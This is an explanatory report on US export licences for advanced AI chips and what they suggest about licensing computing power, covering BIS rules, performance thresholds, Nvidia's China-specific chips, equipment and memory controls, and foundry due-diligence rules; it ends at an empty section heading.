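# US export licences for advanced AI chips as a model for licensing computing power

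## How a US export licence for a computing chip works

A US export licence is permission from the federal government to send a specific item to a specific recipient abroad for a specific use. Since October 2022 exporters have needed one to send the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres, to China and certain other countries. Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly every task) propose requiring a licence for anyone, American or foreign, to own or run a large amount of computing power ("compute"). Chip export licensing is the closest measure already in force, and its record is evidence about whether the wider proposal could work.

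### The Act, the agency and the regulations

The United States divides export licensing among several agencies. The State Department licenses weapons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor equipment, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications and include AI chips. Commerce takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. Congress and successive presidents had by then spent decades trying to balance security against export sales (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The Act's policy section allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as security or foreign policy makes them necessary. It also states that controls are generally less effective when the United States applies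 them alone to goods widely available elsewhere.

Three events can require a licence under the Act, whose text appears in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2018) title. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, a server in Kuala Lumpur is transferred if a new company takes it over, even if it never leaves its rack. The Act requires the President to control all three, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out.

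The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a long list of controlled items. BIS can change the regulations quickly because it does not have to publish a draft and invite comments. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts export controls from most of the general law on how agencies make rules. For example, a rule on chips for China took effect on 15 January 2026, the same day BIS published it.

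The EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. These provisions alone would not cover enough AI chips, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips that American firms design. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the version for advanced computing, which applies to chips that meet the technical description on the control list. Such a chip falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is the direct product of such technology.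 Leading chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose an American company wants to ship Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips to a cloud provider in China. According to BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, whether the company needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, end user and end use, and the conduct of the parties.

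The exporter first matches the chip to an entry on the control list, which for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether the entry covers a chip depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed weighted by the length of the numbers the chip handles. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the product, and BIS has committed to answering within 14 days.

The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Advanced chips bound for these destinations need a licence. The printed regulations also require a licence to export the strongest chips to every other country, but that wording comes from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which left exporters confused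 about which older requirements still applied, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

An export can need a licence because of who the end user is, wherever the end user is located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, supplying a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau has required a licence even if the site is in another country. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS can also restrict a single company, without changing the rules for its whole country, by adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may receive controlled US items only under licence. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications.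 Some entries carry a numbered footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule, so that US law can cover foreign-made goods it would not otherwise reach if the listed company takes part in the deal, even as a middleman.

The last two of the five factors are end use and conduct. The main forbidden uses are weapons programmes and military intelligence. Someone who finances such a project or forwards freight for it can commit a violation without ever handling the goods.

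Our exporter needs a licence, and BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets out what its application must contain to have a real chance of approval. The company must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. It must show that the total processing performance of this product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. It must also describe the physical security of the Chinese site and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power over the internet, the application must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter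 stated. BIS expected the rule to bring in only about 100 extra applications a year, because one application can cover a very large order.

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the timetable for the review. BIS has nine days to ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, an interagency Operating Committee takes the case and its chair decides. Any department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but this excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions, negotiating conditions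 with the applicant, or checking the recipient abroad, so a difficult case can last much longer. If the foreign government blocks such a check, reviewers take that into account.

Reviewers start from one of three standards. The examples come from the January 2026 rule and from eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of the regulation that covers AI chips.

| Review standard | Starting point | Example |
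|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | BIS grants the licence unless reviewers find a reason to refuse | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, for a site in China whose owner has its headquarters outside D:5 and Macau |
| Case by case | No default; reviewers weigh the facts | H200-class chips shipped from the United States to China, with the certifications described above |
| Presumption of denial | BIS refuses unless the applicant overcomes the presumption | More powerful chips for China; H200s sent to China from a third country; H200s for a Chinese company's site outside China |

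The last row means that, oddly, a Chinese cloud company is more likely to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor, Malaysia, because the 2026 rule relaxed the standard only for direct exports to China and Macau.

If BIS intends to deny a licence, it sends the applicant its reasons and allows 20 days for a reply. The applicant can appeal a final denial within the agency, but the Act exempts these decisions from the standard provisions under which courts review agency decisions. If BIS approves, the licence names the parties, the use, the quantity and the dollar value, and normally lasts four years. The exporter must inform the foreign parties in writing of the licence conditions that apply to them. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. BIS can revoke any licence without notice, and can order a ship already at sea to turn back or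 unload.

### Transfer and possession

The licensing procedure in the Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, but not ownership. When the four-year licence expires, the exporter loses the right to ship more chips, but a Chinese company that lawfully received its H200s can keep them without renewing anything.

The law still imposes duties after a chip is sold. A new user or use can require a new licence. Conditions that the foreign buyer accepted remain binding until the chip no longer needs a licence. The law treats statements made to BIS as continuing, so anyone who certified that a chip would serve a civilian purpose must tell the agency in writing if they learn that this has changed. US officials may also visit after delivery to check whether the chips are at the location given in the paperwork.

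The provision closest to regulating possession covers illegally exported chips. Under BIS's *Violations* section, no person may "order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use, sell" or lend an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Because the ban includes storing and using, a company that took no part in smuggling breaks US law if it keeps running its servers after learning that they were smuggled. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* states explicitly that the ban also applies to foreigners, and no licence exception lifts it.

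The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, which investigators may infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances which suggest that goods are going to the wrong place or user. A seller who sees a red flag and asks no questions therefore risks liability, but a buyer who had no reason for suspicion does not, even if the chip was contraband.

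A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section. Commerce can also impose a penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and bar the offender from exporting, all without a criminal trial. A convicted smuggler also forfeits the goods and the proceeds. These penalties work best against people and companies with something to lose in the United States. The government's main recourse against a data-centre operator in China with no American business is to cut off future supply.

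For a buyer in China, US law comes close to requiring a licence to possess an advanced US chip. The buyer cannot lawfully acquire such a chip, transfer it or change its use without US government permission, and cannot lawfully keep one it knows was smuggled. But each licence covers a transaction, and the seller usually holds it. The EAR do not limit how many chips a foreign company may accumulate through lawful shipments, and they do not cover chips made without the listed American technology.

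Every chip inside the United States is "subject to the EAR", but this only means that BIS has jurisdiction over it. A licence is needed only where another rule requires one. A sale from California to Texas is not an export, and the statute's definition of an in-country transfer covers only transfers within foreign countries. An American company can therefore buy 100,000 of the most advanced chips without applying to BIS. Under the same definitions, so can the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, provided the chips stay in the country and no other restriction applies to the buyer. The Act also treats the release of technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export, but the chip rules exempt these "deemed exports". The domestic buyer's main worry is the knowledge rule, which makes it an offence, even within the United States, to buy chips for someone who plans to smuggle them abroad.

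### Why regulators chose chips

The usual argument for regulating AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. The paper lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern. It is detectable, because large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can prevent someone from obtaining chips. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure, report and verify it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the production of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

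Sastry and colleagues also list reasons for doubt. Better algorithms and hardware reduce what a given limit can prevent, some dangerous models need little compute, and controls give people an incentive to evade them. Export licensing faces a further difficulty because the four properties do not all apply at the same point in a chip's life. Concentration helps when chips leave the factory, since BIS needs the cooperation of only a few sellers, and detectability helps once thousands of chips are running in one building. An export licence regulates the stage in between, when a server is in a warehouse or an aircraft hold, in a box that looks much like other boxes.

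A compute licence, which is permission to own, operate or use computing power above a set size, would apply at the later stage. Every holder would need one, whatever their nationality. The size could be set in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, or in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip (about 15,800 TPP). Export limits mostly apply to the individual chip, and the 21,000 TPP limit in the January 2026 rule is about 1.3 H100-equivalents. A compute licence would instead depend on the total in one holder's hands, so a warehouse full of modest chips could need permission even if a single powerful chip did not. It would also have to cover chips that American owners bought without any licence, which the licensing authority would first have to find through sales records or the electricity that large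 data centres use.

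## The 2022 and 2023 rules: which chips need a licence

BIS first set the technical limits for AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed two chips that fell just below them, and BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023. The two versions measure a chip in different ways, which matters to anyone writing a legal threshold for computing power.

### The October 2022 test

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said that China was using advanced computers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. China also had a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, so an exporter could rarely be sure that a chip sold to a civilian buyer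 would stay in civilian hands. BIS therefore required a licence for advanced chips going to any buyer in China, and applied a presumption of denial.

A chip fell under the new entry, 3A090, if it met two conditions. First, it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all its connections except those to working memory. Second, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, both of which come to 4,800. The rule multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually handle short numbers faster than long ones, so a limit on raw speed would depend on which speed the manufacturer advertised.

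The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, and those with slow connections spend more time waiting.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100, a widely used training chip released in 2020, exceeded both limits. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed it was offering Chinese customers a substitute, the A800. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had cut the speed of its chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's connection to the rest of the server added about 64, leaving the total well under the limit of 600. The 2022 rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the limit, so a software setting that the customer could reverse would not have been enough. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed it.

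In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had a link of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, but kept the H100's full speed on the short numbers that AI models mostly use. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip more than three times as powerful as the A100 without a licence, even though the A100 itself needed one.

The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already written in October 2023 that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

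### Total processing performance and performance density

That remark comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the replacement rule. BIS released it on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. The rule dropped the data rate from 3A090. The new entry contains no such test, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) also told clients that it had gone, although BIS said in one of its replies to public comments that it had kept the measure.

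Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule relied on counting "operations", a word that the industry did not use consistently. BIS answered with a formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network requires. Data sheets by convention count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, which doubles their advertised speed, but the formula uses the speed without this shortcut.

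Nvidia's published figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without the shortcut. Multiplying this by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

The second new measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional ("non-planar") transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older circuitry.

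BIS used the two measures to define two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either test in that tier's row.

| Tier | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

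The next table applies both rules to six Nvidia products, using published specifications. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers.

| Chip | TPP | Data link (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
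| H800 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| RTX 4090 | 661 × 8 = 5,288 | 64 (server connection only) | 609 | 8.7 | Not controlled | 3A090.a, but eligible for notification |

The upper limits are 4,800 for total processing performance and 5.92 for performance density, just below the A100's 4,992 and 6.0. In effect, BIS treated the A100, a chip from 2020, as the least powerful one that always needed a licence for China.

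BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided the H100 design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would fall under 3A090.a. If the manufacturer divided the design into ten, however, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, and the density test applies only at 1,600 or above.

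Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule and kept it just within the rule's limits. To stay out of both tiers, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need a density below 1.6, and so an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres. Chipmaking machines cannot print a single piece of silicon larger than about 858 square millimetres. The practical ceiling for a one-piece chip was therefore just under 2,400, provided the chip was larger than 750 square millimetres, which kept its density below 3.2. The H20 uses the H100's large piece of silicon with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, and reaches 2,368. Nvidia also restored the full 900-gigabyte link, because the new rule no longer limited it. The H20 needed no licence for China until April 2025, when the government imposed a separate requirement.

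### Notification for lesser chips

For some 3A090 chips, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the exporter tells BIS about a planned sale and waits for an answer instead of applying for a licence. The exception covers data-centre chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b. It also covers chips, such as the RTX 4090, that have a TPP of 4,800 or more but that the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

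To ship such chips to China or another D:5 country, the exporter must have a written purchase order and file a notification at least 25 days beforehand. BIS reviews the notification with the other export control agencies. On the twenty-fifth day, BIS uses its online system either to issue a confirmation number or to tell the exporter that the exception is not available and a licence is needed. One notification can cover repeated shipments under the same order. The exception excludes military buyers and military uses, and it does not override most other restrictions on particular buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

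Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 need neither a licence nor a notification under 3A090, whatever their density. Nvidia soon sold a slightly slower card in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. This exemption depends partly on how the manufacturer designs and markets a product, but a buyer can put gaming cards in a data centre. BIS recognised this problem and asked the public for a better way to define chips that are not meant for data centres.

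### Following the buyer abroad

The 2022 chip controls applied only to China. BIS added Macau in January 2023, and its later rule on chipmaking equipment cited the risk that buyers there would divert goods to the mainland. By that autumn, BIS was citing credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It made two changes in response.

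The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It added Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns, except for members that also belong to A:5 or A:6, two groups of close partners. BIS did not intend to keep chips from the added countries and generally applied a presumption of approval. The requirement let officials examine a sale before the chips left, in case the real customer was in China.

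The other change was the headquarters test described earlier, which applied even to chips bound for Britain or Japan if the exporter knew who owned the buyer. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad to train models they could not train at home. In the Emirates, for example, BIS would review a local company's application with a presumption of approval and a Chinese-owned company's with a presumption of denial.

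In 2022, BIS had already used the location of a company's headquarters to relax a control. It reviewed applications to supply chipmaking equipment to plants in China case by case if the plants belonged to American or allied companies, and applied a presumption of denial to most others. The 2023 headquarters test moved export control a little closer to a compute licence, because permission now depended on who would hold the chips as well as where they would be. The Entity List had worked this way for years, but only for companies that officials had named individually.

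The test works only if sellers can trace a buyer's ownership, and BIS asked for comments on whether they could get that information. The test applies to the company that receives the chips, not to its customers, so a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that a Singaporean firm owned. BIS knew this and asked cloud companies whether they could identify customers developing large models with dangerous capabilities.

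### What industry objected to

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and published its replies with the 2023 rule. Some commenters wrote that only a few specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Others objected that a computer needed a licence if it contained even one controlled chip. BIS kept that provision because otherwise an exporter could avoid the rule by putting the chip in a server before shipping it.

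Companies also asked for more consultation and time. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A government that announced a domestic compute licence in advance would face the same problem.

The most serious objection was that the controls would help China's own industry. Commenters argued that if the United States acted alone, foreign manufacturers would remove American parts from their products and Chinese suppliers would take over the lost sales. One commenter reported that China's materials suppliers had already benefited. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill the gap, but said it had chosen "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself, and would adjust the controls if this changed. This answer is reasonable, but it becomes weaker as Chinese chips improve.

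Another commenter cited research finding that China's weapons mostly use older chips made in China, and expected the country to develop better ones eventually, but more slowly and at higher cost. BIS replied that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help to design them, do depend on advanced chips. It did not dispute the prediction about cost and delay, which was compatible with US policy. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, had said that the United States no longer aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead but wanted "as large a lead as possible". A control can serve that aim even if China eventually catches up. A plan to halt superintelligence needs more, because a delay in one country would not stop development elsewhere.

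One commenter suggested that exporters' own compliance departments made further rules unnecessary. BIS answered that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". With the A800, for example, Nvidia complied with the 2022 rule in a way that defeated its purpose.

### One chip or a whole cluster

Any fixed limit gives companies a reason to build the best product that falls below it. BIS could respond to the A800 within about a year because it is exempt from most rulemaking procedure and did not need a new law or a treaty amendment. But Nvidia sold A800s and H800s in the meantime, and the new rule did not require Chinese companies to give up chips they had lawfully received. A compute licence threshold fixed in a statute or treaty would be slower to correct.

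A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because 3A090 sets thresholds for each chip but doesn't limit the number. About 6,700 H20s have the same total TPP as 1,000 H100s. The buyer pays for more hardware, electricity and networking, and loses some efficiency in coordinating the chips.

In 2022 BIS set one limit on whole systems. Exporters need a licence for a range of chips and computers, including ones below the 3A090 thresholds, if they know that the items will go into a "supercomputer" in China. The regulations define this as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. Nvidia lists the H20 at 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them in such a hall would count as a supercomputer.

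This control is harder to apply than a limit on chips because the exporter must know what the buyer plans to build, and the buyer can avoid it by spreading the machines over a larger space. The definition also measures 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulating explosions, whereas AI developers mostly use shorter numbers. In 2023 BIS worried that the definition might also be too broad, and asked whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly count as supercomputers. A domestic compute licence based on total capacity would raise similar questions about where one system ends and the next begins.

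The 2023 rule also invited proposals for chips that could not join a large cluster, and BIS might exempt such chips from 3A090. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but no more than 1 gigabyte per second could pass into or out of the group. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. A customer could train small and medium-sized models on such a group but would struggle to combine many groups to train a large one. The proposal would bring back the idea of the 2022 data-rate limit, but apply it to a group of chips instead of a single chip and make it 600 times stricter.

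## Controls on chipmaking equipment, memory and foundries

A licence requirement on AI chips achieves little if the buyer can make similar chips at home, so since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's chip production as well as its chip purchases. Most advanced chips pass through a foundry and then a packaging company. The foundry prints a customer's design onto a silicon wafer, which is cut into pieces called dies. The packaging company mounts one or more dies, often with memory beside them, in a finished chip. US rules now cover both kinds of company and the makers of their machines.

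### Machines and engineers

The October 2022 rule put certain chipmaking machines on the control list. It also required a licence for any item under the EAR, even a spare valve, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. BIS counted a plant as advanced if it made processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, working memory of the 18-nanometre generation or later, or storage chips with at least 128 layers.

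From 12 October 2022, the rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping such a plant develop or make chips, even if every item involved was foreign. This had an immediate effect because chipmaking machines need constant adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. Within days, American toolmakers were withdrawing staff from Chinese plants. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

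The United States could not control lithography machines without the Netherlands and Japan. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, and the Dutch government had kept them out of China since 2019. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon also sell immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a longer wavelength. A plant with only immersion machines can still make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

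The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for newer immersion machines in September. Chinese factories had almost a year after the American rule to stock up on this equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, partly because ASML was filling older orders.

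### Foreign-made tools

Two years after the first rule, BIS found that Chinese companies were still buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology. In response, it released *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* on 2 December 2024. The package covered 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to the agency's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

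The rule greatly extended US jurisdiction. A listed type of machine made abroad can now need a US licence for shipment to China if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American tools. BIS wrote that exporters can presume any integrated circuit comes from such a factory. An etching machine built in Malaysia therefore falls under US law because of the electronics inside it. A second version of the rule covers more types of equipment when certain companies on the Entity List take part in the deal.

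Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands and expected them to announce related controls in exchange, according to The Asia Group's client note *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The rule also exempts exports from any other country that adopts equivalent controls, provided the exporter does not belong to a company based in D:5 or Macau. American toolmakers with factories in other countries did not receive these exemptions. The Columbian cited research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that American suppliers had increasingly shipped to China from other countries, especially since 2019.

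### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips vertically and placing the stack next to the processor. Nearly all advanced data-centre AI chips use it. In 2024 Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM, and BIS placed export controls on it to slow production of those chips.

The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and occupies about 120 square millimetres, which gives a density of nearly 7. The density of ordinary graphics memory is below 0.5. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. As with processors, BIS used a density measure to stop buyers from substituting several smaller stacks.

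The entry does not cover memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that the limits on processors would apply to such packages. But a weak processor falls below those limits, and the memory beside it is still valuable. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in April 2025 that HBM was reaching China weakly soldered to cheap processors so that the buyer could remove and reuse it.

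BIS also had trouble defining an advanced memory plant. In December 2024 it replaced the phrase "18 nanometres" with exact figures for the size and density of memory cells, taken from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later it changed both figures to cover more plants. The roadmap had described a theoretical model, and real chips of that generation had larger cells, so the December definition left out plants that BIS had meant to cover since 2022.

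### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend series of AI chips, has been on the Entity List since 2019. A 2020 extension of the foreign direct product rule stopped TSMC from manufacturing for it. In October 2024, however, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC.

Press reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

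Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, who helped make the case for governing AI through chips, told Reuters that the number was nearly 3 million. Huawei's next model, the 910C, combines two dies, so 2 million would make 1 million chips. Allen's industry sources said that about a quarter failed during packaging, which leaves 750,000. A 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 12,800 TPP, so those chips could have given Huawei the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s.

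In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced AI chips. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and tightened the rules for foundries. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. The following month BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's newest Ascend chips risked breaking US law, because the chips had probably been designed or made in violation of the EAR. In principle, using these Chinese chips therefore requires American permission even in China, but BIS has no practical way to enforce this there.

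### The foundry presumption

In 2023 BIS told TSMC and other foundries to be suspicious of any product that contained HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors also reach the 3A090 limits, as BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company combine them. The foundry might be unable to check, because some contracts forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway.

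The January 2025 rule shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. If a company exports a processor that is of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or that has three-dimensional transistors, the law presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The company must then follow the licence rules for such chips unless it can rebut the presumption.

It can do this by relying on the designer's status or by counting transistors. To count them, it multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds up all the dies in the package. Leaving part of the silicon empty therefore doesn't lower the count. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a rough figure for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a chip reaches the limit of 30 billion at 333 square millimetres, about two-fifths the area of an H100.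 For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS trusts the count only if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside D:5 and Macau, or if one of 24 approved companies packages it. The last column of the table shows how BIS changed these routes in November 2026.

| Way to rebut the presumption | January 2025 rule | Since November 2026, for designers in higher-risk countries |
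|---|---|---|
| Designer's status | The designer is "approved" or "authorised" | Still available |
| Foundry's count | The foundry packages the chip and attests that it is below the limit | Closed |
| Packaging company's count | An approved company packages the chip and attests that it is below the limit | Closed |

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Others can apply, and officials examine their ownership, export record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau are not eligible, because BIS believes they could face pressure to give foundries false information. BIS can suspend or revoke approved status at any time. This status is more like a compute licence than an ordinary export licence is, because it attaches to a company and covers everything the company designs.

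Chip designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries can temporarily hold authorised status in place of approval. They must give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry reports to BIS every quarter on what it made for them. BIS planned to limit this status from 13 April 2026, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer can keep authorised status only for 180 days after applying for approval.

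The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly concerns data centres that rent out computing power, but it also narrowed these routes. A designer can no longer use either transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, says these changes target Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that split a design into pieces below the limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

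The change also affects ordinary businesses. Unless a Singapore start-up gets onto the approved list, its foundry must now presume that even a modest processor is an AI chip. A Chinese designer cannot get onto the list, so according to 이 it cannot rebut that presumption, even for a phone chip. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a wide range of industries (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

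### How many AI chips China makes

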